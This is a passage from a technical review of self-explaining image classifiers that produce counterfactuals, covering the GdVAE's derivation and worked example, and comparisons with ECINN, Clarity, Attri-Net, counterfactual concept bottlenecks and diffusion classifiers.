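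If the concepts are incomplete, a classifier has to lose accuracy or get the missing information another way. Koh and colleagues consider a direct connection from the image to the class, alongside the concepts. This would make the reliance on other features explicit, but correcting a concept would no longer reliably have its full effect on the prediction, since the direct connection might carry the same concept. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a separate unit for the remaining information, which would keep the other units tied to their concepts. It would then be possible to measure how much of a decision the named concepts explain, although the content of the extra unit would still be opaque.

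### The missing edited image

None of these models was designed to show how an image would have to change to receive another label. ProtoPNet can give a partial answer in numbers. In the example with two prototypes and no negative weights, the sparrow would be classified as a Brewer's sparrow if its similarity to that species' head prototype rose from 1.447 to more than 3.954 and the other similarity stayed the same. But the network has no decoder, so it cannot generate an image of such a head. It can only show the prototype, which is the head of a different bird from another photograph.

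A concept bottleneck can be used to answer "what if" questions directly, but in terms of its concepts. Koh and colleagues give the example that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not classified the joint space as too narrow. This describes a change inside the model, and many X-rays could produce the new concept value. Perhaps none of them would leave the other nine concepts unchanged, because a wider joint space may come with fewer bone spurs. Later concept models add a generator to produce an image that matches the changed concepts.

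ProtoVAE and ProtoGMVAE already have a decoder. But in ProtoGMVAE, the class depends on the component probabilities, while the decoder generates the image from a separate code. Changing that code changes the image without directly changing the class scores, so one would have to encode the new image to find its class.

ProtoVAE uses the same code for both purposes, so a search like REVISE could move that code across the decision boundary. But the search would be an addition to the model, and encoding the decoded image again might give a different class from the one the search reached. Gautam and colleagues decoded points between two prototypes, which gradually turned a typical 2 into a typical 7. This shows how the classes differ on average, but not what would have to change in a particular handwritten 2 for the model to classify it as a 7.

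## One model that classifies and produces its own counterfactuals: the GdVAE

The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE) produces counterfactuals without an added search. Haselhoff and colleagues gave it a classification rule simple enough that a formula gives the latent code for any requested confidence. The model's decoder then turns that code into an image. The same few parameters therefore determine the prototypes, the prediction and the counterfactual.

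### Encoder, decoder and prior network

The GdVAE is a conditional variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder receive a class label along with their usual input. In the smile classifier for CelebA, the encoder takes a 64 by 64 pixel image of a face with three colour channels, plus a fourth channel that holds the label. Five convolutional layers and a linear layer turn this input into a distribution q(z|x, y) over 64-dimensional codes. The decoder reconstructs the face from a code and one extra number for the label.

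A small network, the prior network, takes only the class label as input. It outputs the mean μ and covariance S of a Gaussian p(z|y), which describes where the codes of that class should lie. S is diagonal, so it has one variance per latent dimension. When there are two classes, they share S.

The mean of each class is its prototype. As in ProtoVAE, the decoder can turn this prototype into an image, but the GdVAE has only one per class.

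### Classification by distance to the prototypes

An ordinary network would now need a last layer with learned weights. The GdVAE applies Bayes' theorem instead:

p(y|z) = p(z|y) · p(y) / Σ_j p(z|j) · p(j)

The prior network supplies p(z|y), and p(y) is the class frequency. The classifier has no parameters of its own, so the prototypes the decoder visualizes are the ones the classifier uses.

For two classes c and k, the confidence depends only on f, the difference between the logarithms of their numerators. Both logarithms contain the same quadratic term in z because the classes share S. The two terms cancel, which leaves a linear rule:

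f(z) = w · z + b

w = S⁻¹(μ_c − μ_k)

b = −½ μ_c · S⁻¹μ_c + ½ μ_k · S⁻¹μ_k + ln( p(c) / p(k) )

This has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary two-class network, except that the weights follow from the prototypes and the variances. If the classes are equally frequent, one can also write the rule as

f(z) = ½ · ( D(z, μ_k)² − D(z, μ_c)² )

where D is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared difference in each dimension by the variance in that dimension. The predicted class is simply the one with the nearer prototype. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) similarly assigns each image to the nearest cluster mean.

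### Classifying an image whose label is unknown

The encoder needs the class label, but at test time the model has to find that label. Haselhoff and colleagues solve this with a form of expectation maximisation. The model starts with the class frequencies as its estimate. It draws 20 codes, choosing the label for each one at random according to the current estimate, and classifies every code with Bayes' theorem. The average confidence becomes the new estimate, and the model repeats the process. Haselhoff and colleagues use three rounds because the estimates on MNIST had settled by then.

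Suppose that, for a certain photograph, codes drawn with the label "smiling" receive an average confidence of 95% in "smiling", and codes drawn with the label "not smiling" receive 65%. Starting from 50%, the estimate after one round is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 65% = 80%

The next round draws more of its codes with the label "smiling" and gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%. The round after that gives 92%, close to the 93% at which the estimate would stop changing.

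The loop fails if the codes depend mainly on the label and hardly on the photograph. If "smiling" always led to 95% and "not smiling" always to 5%, the estimate would remain at 50% for every face. Training has to prevent this, and it does so with an objective in two parts:

M1 = reconstruction error + KL( q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z|y) ) − ln p(y)

M2 = reconstruction error + KL( q(z|x, y) ‖ N(0, I) ) − ln p(y|z)

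M1 draws the codes of each class towards that class's prototype, but does not penalise a code for being equally close to the wrong prototype. The last term of M2 adds that penalty, because it is large when the classifier has little confidence in the true class. The divergence in M2 draws all codes towards the same normal distribution, which makes them depend less on the label. The two parts have equal weight.

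Running the same loop during training also raised accuracy on MNIST to 96.0%, from 88.6% when the training codes were drawn with the true labels. Rescaling the reconstruction and classification terms then raised it to 99.0%.

### Solving for the counterfactual

Let z be the code of the original image and d the requested value of f. To request a confidence p in class c, one sets d = ln( p / (1 − p) ). The counterfactual code z′ is the solution to

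minimise dist(z, z′) subject to f(z′) = d

Here, the requested value must be met exactly, unlike in the objective of Wachter and colleagues. Because f is linear, the solution takes only a few lines to derive.

Write the squared distance as (z′ − z) · V(z′ − z), where V is the identity matrix for ordinary Euclidean distance and S⁻¹ for Mahalanobis distance. At the closest point that meets the condition, the gradient of the distance must be parallel to the gradient of f, which is w everywhere. V(z′ − z) is therefore a multiple of w, and the counterfactual lies on a straight line from z:

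z′ = z + k · v, with v = V⁻¹w

Inserting this into w · z′ + b = d gives the length of the step:

k = (d − w · z − b) / (w · v)

With Euclidean distance, v = w, and the step crosses the decision boundary at a right angle. With Mahalanobis distance, v = Sw. Sw equals μ_c − μ_k by the definition of w, so this step runs parallel to the line between the two prototypes. Haselhoff and colleagues call both local counterfactuals.

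The GdVAE also has a global counterfactual, which moves straight towards the prototype of the other class. It uses v = μ_k − z with the same formula for k. It meets the request exactly but does not minimise either distance. It is meant to show what the model treats as typical of the other class.

The local solutions are optimal only for distances in the latent space. Haselhoff and colleagues use earlier work on the geometry of VAEs to argue that codes separated by a small Mahalanobis distance also decode into images separated by a small pixel distance. This requires the encoder's codes to follow the Gaussian distributions given by the prior network. They acknowledge that if the match is poor, a curved path such as C3LT's might lead to a closer image.

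### An example with two dimensions

Suppose that the latent space has two dimensions and that smiling and unsmiling faces are equally common. The variances are 1 and 4, so S = diag(1, 4). The smiling prototype is μ_c = (2, 2) and the unsmiling one is μ_k = (0, −2). Then

w = ( (2 − 0)/1, (2 + 2)/4 ) = (2, 1)

b = −½ · (4/1 + 4/4) + ½ · (0/1 + 4/4) = −2

A photograph with the code z = (2, 1) has f = 2·2 + 1·1 − 2 = 3, which gives a confidence of 95.3% in "smiling". The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.25 to the smiling prototype and 6.25 to the unsmiling one, and half the difference is 3, which matches f.

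f has to fall by 3 to reach the decision boundary. For the Euclidean counterfactual, w · v = 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 and k = −3/5, which gives z′ = (2, 1) − 0.6 · (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4). For the Mahalanobis counterfactual, v = (2, 4), w · v = 8 and k = −3/8. For the global counterfactual, v = (−2, −3), w · v = −7 and k = 3/7.

Requesting 5% confidence in "smiling" sets d = −2.94, so f has to fall by 5.94. Every step keeps its direction but becomes 1.98 times as long.

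| Counterfactual | Code at 50% | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Code at 5% | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, Euclidean | (0.80, 0.40) | 1.34 | 1.24 | (−0.38, −0.19) | 2.66 | 2.45 |
| Local, Mahalanobis | (1.25, −0.50) | 1.68 | 1.06 | (0.51, −1.97) | 3.32 | 2.10 |
| Global | (1.14, −0.29) | 1.55 | 1.07 | (0.30, −1.55) | 3.06 | 2.12 |

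Each local version is the shortest by its own measure. The Mahalanobis version makes most of its change in the second dimension, where codes vary more, so a step of 1.5 is less unusual. On faces, the Euclidean and Mahalanobis images of the same person differed by only about 3% in brightness, and Haselhoff and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable.

The global counterfactual is nearly as short as the Mahalanobis one here because the photograph's code lies close to the smiling prototype. For a more unusual face, it could be much longer. At the unsmiling prototype, f is −4, which corresponds to a confidence of 1.8% in "smiling". If the requested confidence is exactly this value, k is 1 and the global counterfactual of every photograph is the prototype itself, so the code retains nothing of the original person.

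### From the code back to an image

The formula guarantees the requested confidence for the code z′. This guarantee applies to the decoded image only if the encoder exactly reverses the decoder.

Training therefore includes a consistency loss. It decodes z′ into an image x′, encodes x′ and penalises the divergence

KL( q(z|x′) ‖ q(z′|x) )

Here q(z′|x) is the original distribution of codes, shifted by the formula with its variance unchanged. Training samples the requested values of d at random between −2.94 and 2.94, which corresponds to confidences from 5% to 95%, and uses either the Euclidean or the global step, also at random.

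Haselhoff and colleagues varied the weight of this loss on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. Without it, the correlation between requested and reached confidence was already about 0.90, but most counterfactuals ended up near 0% or 100%, so they changed the class without matching the request. With a weight of 1, the correlation rose to 0.97, but the images became less realistic, probably because more of them lay near the decision boundary. There are few real images to learn from there, since people rarely write a digit halfway between a 0 and a 1.

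The class label is another possible source of mismatch. In the diagram on their poster, Haselhoff and colleagues give the decoder the label 0 for the reconstruction and 1 for the counterfactual. The formula describes only the shift in the code, so part of the visible difference between the two images could come from the changed label.

### Accuracy

Haselhoff and colleagues compared the GdVAE with a black-box model that has the same kind of encoder but trains a separate network for classification. They also tested importance sampling, which replaces the loop with a check of how well the decoder rebuilds the image under each possible label. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over four training runs. "Augmented" means the GdVAE used ProtoVAE's preprocessing and randomly altered training images.

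| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 99.0 | 55.0 | 94.7 |
| GdVAE | 99.0 | 65.1 | 96.7 |
| Black box | 99.3 | 69.0 | 96.7 |
| ProtoVAE | 99.1 | 76.6 | 96.6 |
| GdVAE, augmented | 98.7 | 76.8 | 96.8 |

On digits and faces, the GdVAE is about as accurate as the black box. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 3.9 points lower, several times the variation between runs. The gap could come from using the same code for classification and reconstruction, from having only one prototype per class, or from the loop, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

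The black box was trained without the augmented images, so the augmented GdVAE's 76.8% does not show that it can beat a black box. The near tie with ProtoVAE is also less impressive than it looks, because Haselhoff and colleagues gave ProtoVAE their own compact network and a single prototype per class. In experiments by Blanchard and colleagues, ProtoVAE classified 84.6% of CIFAR-10 correctly with its original architecture and 100 prototypes in total.

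The augmented GdVAE did reconstruct images better than ProtoVAE, with a mean squared pixel error on CIFAR-10 of 0.0118 against 0.0269. When Haselhoff and colleagues rescaled ProtoVAE's reconstruction term to match the GdVAE's, ProtoVAE's error fell to 0.0092, but its accuracy dropped from 76.6% to 58.4%. The balance between reconstruction and classification can thus matter more than the choice between the two models.

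### Quality of the counterfactuals

Haselhoff and colleagues tested counterfactuals on the MNIST digits 0 and 1 and on smiles in CelebA. They compared the GdVAE's formula with five other methods, using each to explain the GdVAE's classifier. Progressive Exaggeration used a newly trained encoder and decoder, while GANalyze, C3LT, UDID and ECINN used the GdVAE's existing latent space. UDID was designed to find meaningful directions in a GAN without labels. ECINN takes a straight step like the GdVAE's but estimates the class means from the data after training.

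In the table, the correlation and the confidence error measure consistency, and the pixel error measures proximity. The confidence error is the mean squared difference between requested and reached confidences, and the pixel error is also a mean square. Both errors are multiplied by 100. Lower values are better for every metric except the correlation.

| Method | MNIST correlation | MNIST confidence error | MNIST FID | MNIST pixel error | CelebA correlation | CelebA confidence error | CelebA FID | CelebA pixel error |
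|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANalyze | 0.84 | 6.75 | 54.9 | 6.33 | 0.78 | 5.42 | 147.4 | 13.47 |
| UDID | 0.85 | 8.82 | 38.9 | 7.44 | 0.86 | 4.22 | 178.2 | 13.73 |
| ECINN | 0.93 | 1.76 | 87.3 | 3.47 | 0.72 | 5.68 | 95.4 | 1.16 |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 0.97 | 0.50 | 108.9 | 25.73 | 0.94 | 1.22 | 191.7 | 1.54 |
| C3LT | 0.89 | 6.32 | 57.1 | 5.83 | 0.90 | 3.94 | 101.5 | 3.97 |
| GdVAE, local (Euclidean) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 91.2 | 4.58 | 0.81 | 3.65 | 85.5 | 0.99 |
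| GdVAE, local (Mahalanobis) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 89.9 | 4.10 | 0.82 | 3.51 | 85.6 | 0.92 |
| GdVAE, global | 0.97 | 0.55 | 125.5 | 6.23 | 0.89 | 2.08 | 128.9 | 5.81 |

On faces, the local versions stay closest to the original photograph and have the best FID. Their FID lead over ECINN is uncertain because it is only about 10 points, and ECINN's FID had a standard deviation of 14.5 points across training runs. Their consistency is much weaker, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Progressive Exaggeration.

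However, a method can have a high correlation without producing the requested confidences. One that moved the confidence to 0% for every request below 50% and to 100% for every other request would have a correlation of about 0.87 and a confidence error of about 8.8 over the 19 confidences requested for each image. UDID's results on MNIST are almost exactly these, so it was probably doing little more than switching the class. On CelebA, this hypothetical method would have a higher correlation than the GdVAE's local versions, but its confidence error would be more than twice as large.

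The confidence error is easier to interpret because its square root is the typical gap between the requested and actual confidence. On faces, this gap was about 19 percentage points for the Mahalanobis version, 14 for the global version and 11 for Progressive Exaggeration. A user who requests a face at 50% from the Mahalanobis version may well receive one that the classifier rates at 30% or 70%. On MNIST, the Mahalanobis version missed by about 9 points. The formula is exact for codes, so all of this error arises when the model decodes the counterfactual and encodes it again.

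There is a trade-off between realism and consistency in these results. UDID has the best FID on MNIST but also the largest confidence error. For counterfactuals with a confidence between 10% and 90%, Haselhoff and colleagues measured an FID of 104 for UDID and 101 for the GdVAE's Euclidean version. For more extreme confidences, the scores were 42 and 92, respectively. Much of UDID's advantage thus came from avoiding the difficult region near the decision boundary. On CelebA, the Euclidean version scored about 86 in both ranges, perhaps because half-smiles occur in real photographs.

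An FID of 86 is still poor compared with the values below 5 that diffusion methods reach on CelebA smiles. The image sizes, classifiers and test procedures differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But part of the gap is probably real, because a code of only 64 numbers loses much of a face's detail.

### Prototypes that look female

The smile classifier's prototypes look female, revealing a link to gender that neither the local counterfactuals nor the other methods had shown. A local counterfactual changes the image as little as possible, so a man who stops smiling still looks like a man, and nothing in the pair of images points to gender. The global counterfactuals reveal the link because they approach the same two prototypes whoever is in the photograph.

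Haselhoff and colleagues then measured the classifier's accuracy for each gender. It was right about smiles for 91.1% of the women and 89.9% of the men. The difference of 1.2 points fits the suspicion of bias, but it is smaller than the standard deviation of the result for men, which was 1.4.

Another reason for caution is that the weights w depend only on the difference between the two prototypes, so any feature they share cancels out. If the smiling and unsmiling prototypes look equally female, looking female does not by itself make the classifier more likely to predict "smiling". The prototypes would then mainly show which faces are most common in the dataset. To find out whether gender influences the prediction, one could check whether one prototype looks more female than the other, or change the gender of a face and classify it again. The poster appropriately presents the female prototypes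 as a possible sign of bias in either the classifier or the dataset.

The latent space seems to separate a person's identity from the smile. Haselhoff and colleagues added the same random vector to both prototypes and decoded the results. Each pair of images showed what looked like one person, once smiling and once not.

### Limits of the model and of the tests

The method changes all at once the features that distinguish the classes, so the viewer cannot separate their individual effects. Progressive Exaggeration has the same limitation. Haselhoff and colleagues suggest that several prototypes per class might allow finer control and improve accuracy.

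All the measurements in the counterfactual table come from two-class tasks. With more classes, one can swap the scores of the predicted class and the target class, but this does not guarantee that the classifier will predict the target. On MNIST with all ten digits, such counterfactuals changed the prediction in 99% of cases with the local version and 100% with the global one. On CIFAR-10, they did so in 89% and 97% of cases. The CIFAR-10 edits mainly changed colours and slightly altered shapes. If changing an animal's colour makes the classifier predict a vehicle, this shows that the classifier is sensitive to colour, but the edited image looks more like an adversarial example than a picture of a vehicle.

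The networks were small, and the images in the quantitative tests were at most 64 by 64 pixels. Haselhoff and colleagues also inserted a GdVAE between the encoder and decoder of a trained StyleGAN to produce counterfactuals for faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The smile changed while the background stayed the same, but they published only example images, without scores.

The comparison with other methods is uneven and partly favours the GdVAE. Every method trained for 24 epochs (passes through the training data), whereas the original version of Progressive Exaggeration trained for 300. In a separate test with an ordinary classifier, Progressive Exaggeration's FID on CelebA fell from 185 after 24 epochs to 147 after 48 and 120 after 96, while its correlation stayed at 0.96 to 0.97. Its FID was still improving when the test ended, but had not reached the 86 of the GdVAE's local versions.

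GANalyze, C3LT, UDID and ECINN worked in a latent space that had been trained with the consistency loss to suit the GdVAE's own straight steps. This may have helped them, since the space was already well ordered, but it left little opportunity to find a better path. Haselhoff and colleagues also had to modify several methods. For example, C3LT normally only switches the class, so they added a loss that trains it to match a requested confidence. The results are therefore good evidence about how to produce counterfactuals for a GdVAE, but much weaker evidence about whether someone who needs an explained classifier should choose a GdVAE or an ordinary network with a post-hoc method.

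Training is also slow for such a small model. One epoch on CelebA took an hour on an A6000 graphics processor, and all 24 epochs took about a day. The encoder has to process each image once for every possible label, so the computation grows with the number of classes. More rounds of the loop would make training less stable, because the gradients must pass back through every round.

Haselhoff and colleagues describe the model as fully transparent, and anyone with the code of a photograph can repeat the classification and the counterfactual step by hand. But a deep network calculated the 64 numbers in that code from 12,288 pixel values. If the network encoded makeup and a raised mouth corner in the same dimension, nobody could tell from the sum w · z which of the two led the model to classify the face as "smiling".

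## Other classifiers that generate their own counterfactuals

When a separate generator edits the image, it can be hard to tell what the edit reflects. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), it could reflect the classifier's decision boundary, patterns the generator learned from its training images, or a side effect of the search. The GdVAE reduces this uncertainty because its prototypes determine both the prediction and the edit. Several other models both classify images and produce counterfactuals, but they differ in how much the two tasks have in common.

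### ECINN

ECINN, one of the methods that Haselhoff and colleagues compared with the GdVAE, was designed for a different kind of model, the invertible neural network. Every step of such a network can be undone, so images and codes match one to one. The code therefore contains as many numbers as the image.

*ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) starts from a trained invertible network f with one mean μ per class. The network assigns an image x to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's code z = f(x). This is the GdVAE's rule with every variance set to 1 and all classes equally frequent.

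To turn an image of class p into one of class q, ECINN first groups the training images by the class the network predicts for them and averages the codes in each group. The difference between the two averages, Δ, gives the direction of the edit:

x′ = f⁻¹( f(x) + α · Δ )

Hvilshøj and colleagues expect features such as the background and the pose to cancel out in the averages, so that Δ contains only what distinguishes the classes. A formula gives the step length that puts the code exactly on the decision boundary:

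α₀ = −(w · z + b) / (w · Δ)

w = μ_q − μ_p

b = −½ (μ_p + μ_q) · w

ECINN also makes a more convincing counterfactual with the step α₁ = 4/5 + α₀/2. If an image's code equals the average of its class and the averages match the network's means, then α₀ is 0.5 and α₁ is 1.05, which takes the code slightly past the average of the other class. Hvilshøj and colleagues chose this formula by rule of thumb and do not guarantee that the prediction will change, but they observed that it did in practice.

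Invertibility gives ECINN an advantage over the GdVAE. Encoding the finished image returns exactly the code that produced it, so an image meant to lie on the boundary does lie there, apart from rounding. The GdVAE's confidence errors arise in this encoding step. ECINN had similar errors in the comparison by Haselhoff and colleagues, but there it used the GdVAE's encoder and decoder, which do not exactly reverse each other.

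Hvilshøj and colleagues tested ECINN on images where they knew which pixels mattered. They gave each MNIST digit a random new label and added a white dot at the top left, in one of ten positions that indicated the label. The counterfactuals moved the dot to the position of the requested class and left the digit unchanged. In counterfactuals on the decision boundary, the dot almost disappeared.

On low-resolution faces from CelebA-HQ, ECINN changed smiles without altering the hair, skin colour or background, but it had trouble opening and closing mouths. The paper shows this with example images and doesn't report flip rates. The networks' error rates were close to those of Inception-V3, an ordinary classifier: 7.4% against 6.6% for smiles, 12.7% against 10.8% for heavy makeup, and 4.9% against 5.7% for lipstick.

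When ECINN added or removed lipstick, it changed the whole face in almost the same way as for heavy makeup. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that the lipstick classifier had learned to detect makeup in general. This conclusion depends on how closely Δ matches w. The choice between two classes depends only on w · z, so any part of Δ perpendicular to w changes the picture without affecting that choice. People who wear lipstick often wear other makeup, so the averages behind Δ would include that makeup even if the classifier ignored it. The GdVAE's Euclidean version avoids this problem by moving along w.

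### Clarity

*Clarity* describes a classifier that works on the codes of a variational autoencoder. Whereas REVISE has to decode each candidate for an ordinary classifier, Clarity applies small classifiers directly to the code, which has only 16 numbers for MNIST. The same classifiers guide the search for a counterfactual, which minimises

(1/M) Σ_m ℓ( C_m(z′), y′ ) + λ · dist(z, z′)

Here C_1 to C_M are the M classifiers and y′ is the target class. Averaging over the classifiers makes the search more stable. The search ends when their average confidence in y′ reaches 99%, and the decoder then generates the image. Computing the gradient is up to ten times faster than in REVISE because the gradient does not have to pass through the decoder.

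The paper also explains why REVISE sometimes produces images that resemble no digit. An ordinary classifier's boundary can lie anywhere in the empty region between the classes. The autoencoder compresses this region into a thin layer of the latent space. A short step through this layer raises the classifier's confidence from almost 0% to almost 100%, so the search can stop at an unrealistic image.

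To test this explanation, the researchers trained 50 classifiers of each kind and tracked their confidence along lines between the codes of two digits. The confidence of classifiers trained on images jumped abruptly and sometimes rose and fell several times, while that of classifiers trained on codes rose smoothly. Given a 5 to turn into a 1, REVISE produced an arbitrary symbol that its classifier classified as a 1, while Clarity produced a more realistic 1.

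However, Clarity's better pictures explain only Clarity's own classifications. The arbitrary symbol correctly shows that the ordinary classifier accepts nonsense as a 1, which its owner would want to know. The paper acknowledges that Clarity cannot be used to examine an outside classifier. Clarity is also less accurate than the classifiers trained on images, scoring 96% on MNIST compared with about 99%, although both kinds had the same overall architecture.

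Clarity uses the same classifiers for prediction and search, but its decoder is not used for prediction. The 99% confidence applies to the latent code, and the search does not re-encode the finished image to check that it would receive the same label. Clarity therefore has no equivalent of the GdVAE's consistency loss.

### Attri-Net

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, built a classifier that makes a separate counterfactual for each finding and bases its prediction on the changes. For a finding c, a generator produces a map M_c(x) with one number per pixel, which the model adds to the X-ray:

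x̂ = x + M_c(x)

A discriminator compares the result with real X-rays that do not show the finding, so the generator learns to remove it. Training also penalises large maps, twice as strongly when the finding is absent.

The classifier never uses the X-ray directly. It divides the map of 320 by 320 pixels into 100 blocks, averages each block and computes

confidence in c = σ( Σ_ij w_ij · m_ij )

where m_ij is the average of a block, w_ij is its learned weight and σ converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 1. The generator's parameters therefore produce both the counterfactual and all the evidence for the prediction.

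The explanation is the map multiplied by the weights. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023) presented an earlier version in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* and called such models faithful by definition, because "the explanation is the decision mechanism". The contributions in the weighted map add up to the score, but users see only the positive ones, so they miss evidence against the finding. The counterfactual also contains details that the classifier cannot use. If the generator brightens half of a block and darkens the other half equally, the change is visible but cancels out in the average.

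Attri-Net can only remove findings, so it leaves a healthy X-ray almost unchanged and cannot show what would make the classifier detect an enlarged heart in it. It is also meant to remove all signs of the disease, which may be more than is needed to change the prediction. Sun and colleagues show examples of the edited X-rays but do not report how often Attri-Net itself would label them free of the finding.

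They compared its maps with five post-hoc methods applied to a ResNet-50 classifier. Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP produce heatmaps, while Gifsplanation makes counterfactuals by shifting an autoencoder's latent code. They also compared them with B-cos, a self-explainable network whose prediction is a weighted sum of the input pixels.

The first three columns of the table show class sensitivity. Sun and colleagues measured it by placing the explanations of four X-rays, only one of which showed the finding, in a grid and calculating the share of the total attribution that fell on that one. The score is 0.25 if the attribution is spread evenly across the four X-rays and 1 if it all falls on the one with the finding. The last three columns show disease sensitivity, the share of the attribution that lies inside the area experts marked as diseased.

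| Method | Class, ChestX-ray8 | Class, CheXpert | Class, VinDr-CXR | Disease, ChestX-ray8 | Disease, CheXpert | Disease, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.263 | 0.303 | 0.267 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.191 | 0.176 | 0.125 | 0.192 | 0.061 |
| LIME | 0.229 | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.122 | 0.103 | 0.031 |
| SHAP | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.306 | 0.278 | 0.219 | 0.067 |
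| Gifsplanation | 0.688 | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.052 |
| B-cos | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.259 | 0.089 |
| Attri-Net | 0.951 | 0.684 | 0.862 | 0.158 | 0.207 | 0.075 |
| Attri-Net, guided | 0.965 | 0.622 | 0.920 | 0.327 | 0.400 | 0.156 |

Attri-Net scores much higher than the post-hoc methods on class sensitivity, but its training directly encourages this with a penalty on large maps, which keeps the map small when a finding is absent. In a test on ChestX-ray8, adding this penalty raised the class sensitivity score from 0.665 to 0.954. The post-hoc methods had no such training and explained a different classifier, so the comparison does not show which method explains its own classifier more faithfully.

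In disease sensitivity, the unguided version of Attri-Net scored below SHAP and B-cos on two of the three datasets, while the guided version scored highest on all three. The guided version's training penalised any part of the map outside masks drawn from a small number of expert annotations, which is close to what disease sensitivity measures. Guidance is still useful, since the improvement carried over to new X-rays and was much smaller when B-cos received the same guidance.

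The simple linear classifier at the end does not by itself make the maps meaningful, because it can also work with maps that people find hard to interpret. When Sun and colleagues trained the generator only to classify, without a discriminator or a penalty on large maps, class sensitivity fell to 0.436, but AUC fell only slightly, from 0.779 to 0.756. AUC is the probability that a random X-ray with the finding scores higher than one without it.

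Sun and colleagues also added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. Attri-Net learns an average map for each finding, and the text was legible in the one for enlarged hearts. The strongest 10% of that map's pixels covered 74.7% of the text. After training with a mask that excluded the text, the figure fell to 0.2%. Developers can thus use the average map to find a shortcut they do not know about, at least when it always appears in the same place, but they have to recognise it before they can correct it with a mask.

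Attri-Net had an AUC of 0.873 on CheXpert, compared with 0.875 for ResNet-50, and scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 on the other two datasets. Guidance lowered Attri-Net's AUC on CheXpert to 0.848. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided model had benefited from features unrelated to the disease.

### Counterfactual concept bottleneck models

In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024) argue that an edited image can be hard to read because its changes may be spread over thousands of pixels. Their model produces a list of changed concepts instead. In their example, an X-ray shows a knee with a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and the model predicts grade 2 arthritis. If a user removes the bone spurs from the list, the prediction stays the same. If the user requests grade 1, the model returns a list in which the joint space is normal and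 the bone spurs remain.

The model first encodes the image as a latent code z. A concept predictor turns z into concepts, and a class predictor turns the concepts into a class. Another network then takes z, the concepts, the predicted class and the requested class, and produces a second code z′. The same concept and class predictors process z′:

image → z → concepts → class

z, concepts, class, requested class → z′ → new concepts → new class

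Training rewards the model when the new class matches the request and penalises the distance between the distributions of z and z′, so that few concepts change. The two paths share their predictors, but the original prediction does not use the network that generates z′. This network can therefore produce a larger change than necessary, and Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the smallest one.

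They compared the model with four post-hoc methods that look for counterfactuals among the concepts of an ordinary bottleneck. The model's new concepts led to the requested class in 98.5% of cases on average over three datasets, compared with 94.3% for the best post-hoc method. For 200 bird species, the model reached 99.0% and the post-hoc methods between 66.2% and 95.2%. The model took a few seconds for the birds, while the two step-by-step search methods took up to a few hours. The success rates come from the model's own class predictor, so they measure validity directly, but only for lists of concepts.

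Training the two paths together also made the model rely less on a feature that was only correlated with the class. Dominici and colleagues made a dataset of simple shapes in which the class depended on whether an image contained either a square or a heart. They coloured the objects green in 85% of the images that did, and red or blue in 85% of those that didn't. In an ordinary bottleneck, changing the colour concepts had an average effect of 0.17 on the prediction, about as much as changing the shapes. In their model, the effect of colour was 0.02, while the effects of the three shapes rose to between 0.18 and 0.32.

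They attribute this to the preference for counterfactuals with few changes, which leads the class predictor to rely on a few decisive concepts. In this dataset, those were also the right concepts, because shape completely determined the class, while colour only predicted it most of the time. If a misleading concept were the better predictor, the same preference might make the model rely on it more.

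Dominici and colleagues report that the model classified about as well as a black box and an ordinary concept bottleneck. But it has no decoder, so it cannot show what the knee would look like with a normal joint space. Extra information can also leak through its concepts, as in other concept bottlenecks.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model that takes a class label as input can classify images without an added classification layer. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the procedure. One adds random noise ε to the image and lets the network predict that noise once for every possible label. After repeating this with many noise samples, one calculates for each label c

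error(c) = average of ‖ ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε ‖²

where x_t is the noisy image and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The label with the lowest error wins, because a label that fits the image helps the network separate the image from the noise.

*Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that compares the reconstructed image with the original. The method tests every label with the same 501 noise samples. For each sample, the label with the smallest reconstruction error gets one vote, and the classifier chooses the label with the most votes. This worked better than averaging the errors, probably because a few very noisy samples can dominate an average.

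To make a counterfactual, they add some noise to the image and remove it again while giving the network the other label. At each step they combine a prediction made with the label and one made without it:

x̃ = (1 + w) · x̂(with label) − w · x̂(without label)

They set w to 7.5, which strongly exaggerates the features associated with the label. In their examples, a melanoma changes in colour and intensity to look healthy, and the signs of fluid around both lungs become weaker. They also reconstruct the image with its original label and subtract one result from the other to show where they differ.

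The same weights classify the image and generate the counterfactual, but the calculations differ. Classification compares reconstructions made in one step without exaggeration, while the counterfactual takes 256 steps with exaggeration. Knowing whether the edited image would receive the other label therefore requires classifying it again with the 501 samples. Favero and colleagues show their counterfactuals as pictures and difference maps, but their main results don't include a flip rate.

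One could also explain the decision more exactly by calculating how much each pixel favours one label over the other, because the reconstruction error is a sum over pixels. Favero and colleagues instead show difference maps between two generated images, and these images can differ in places that had little influence on the vote.

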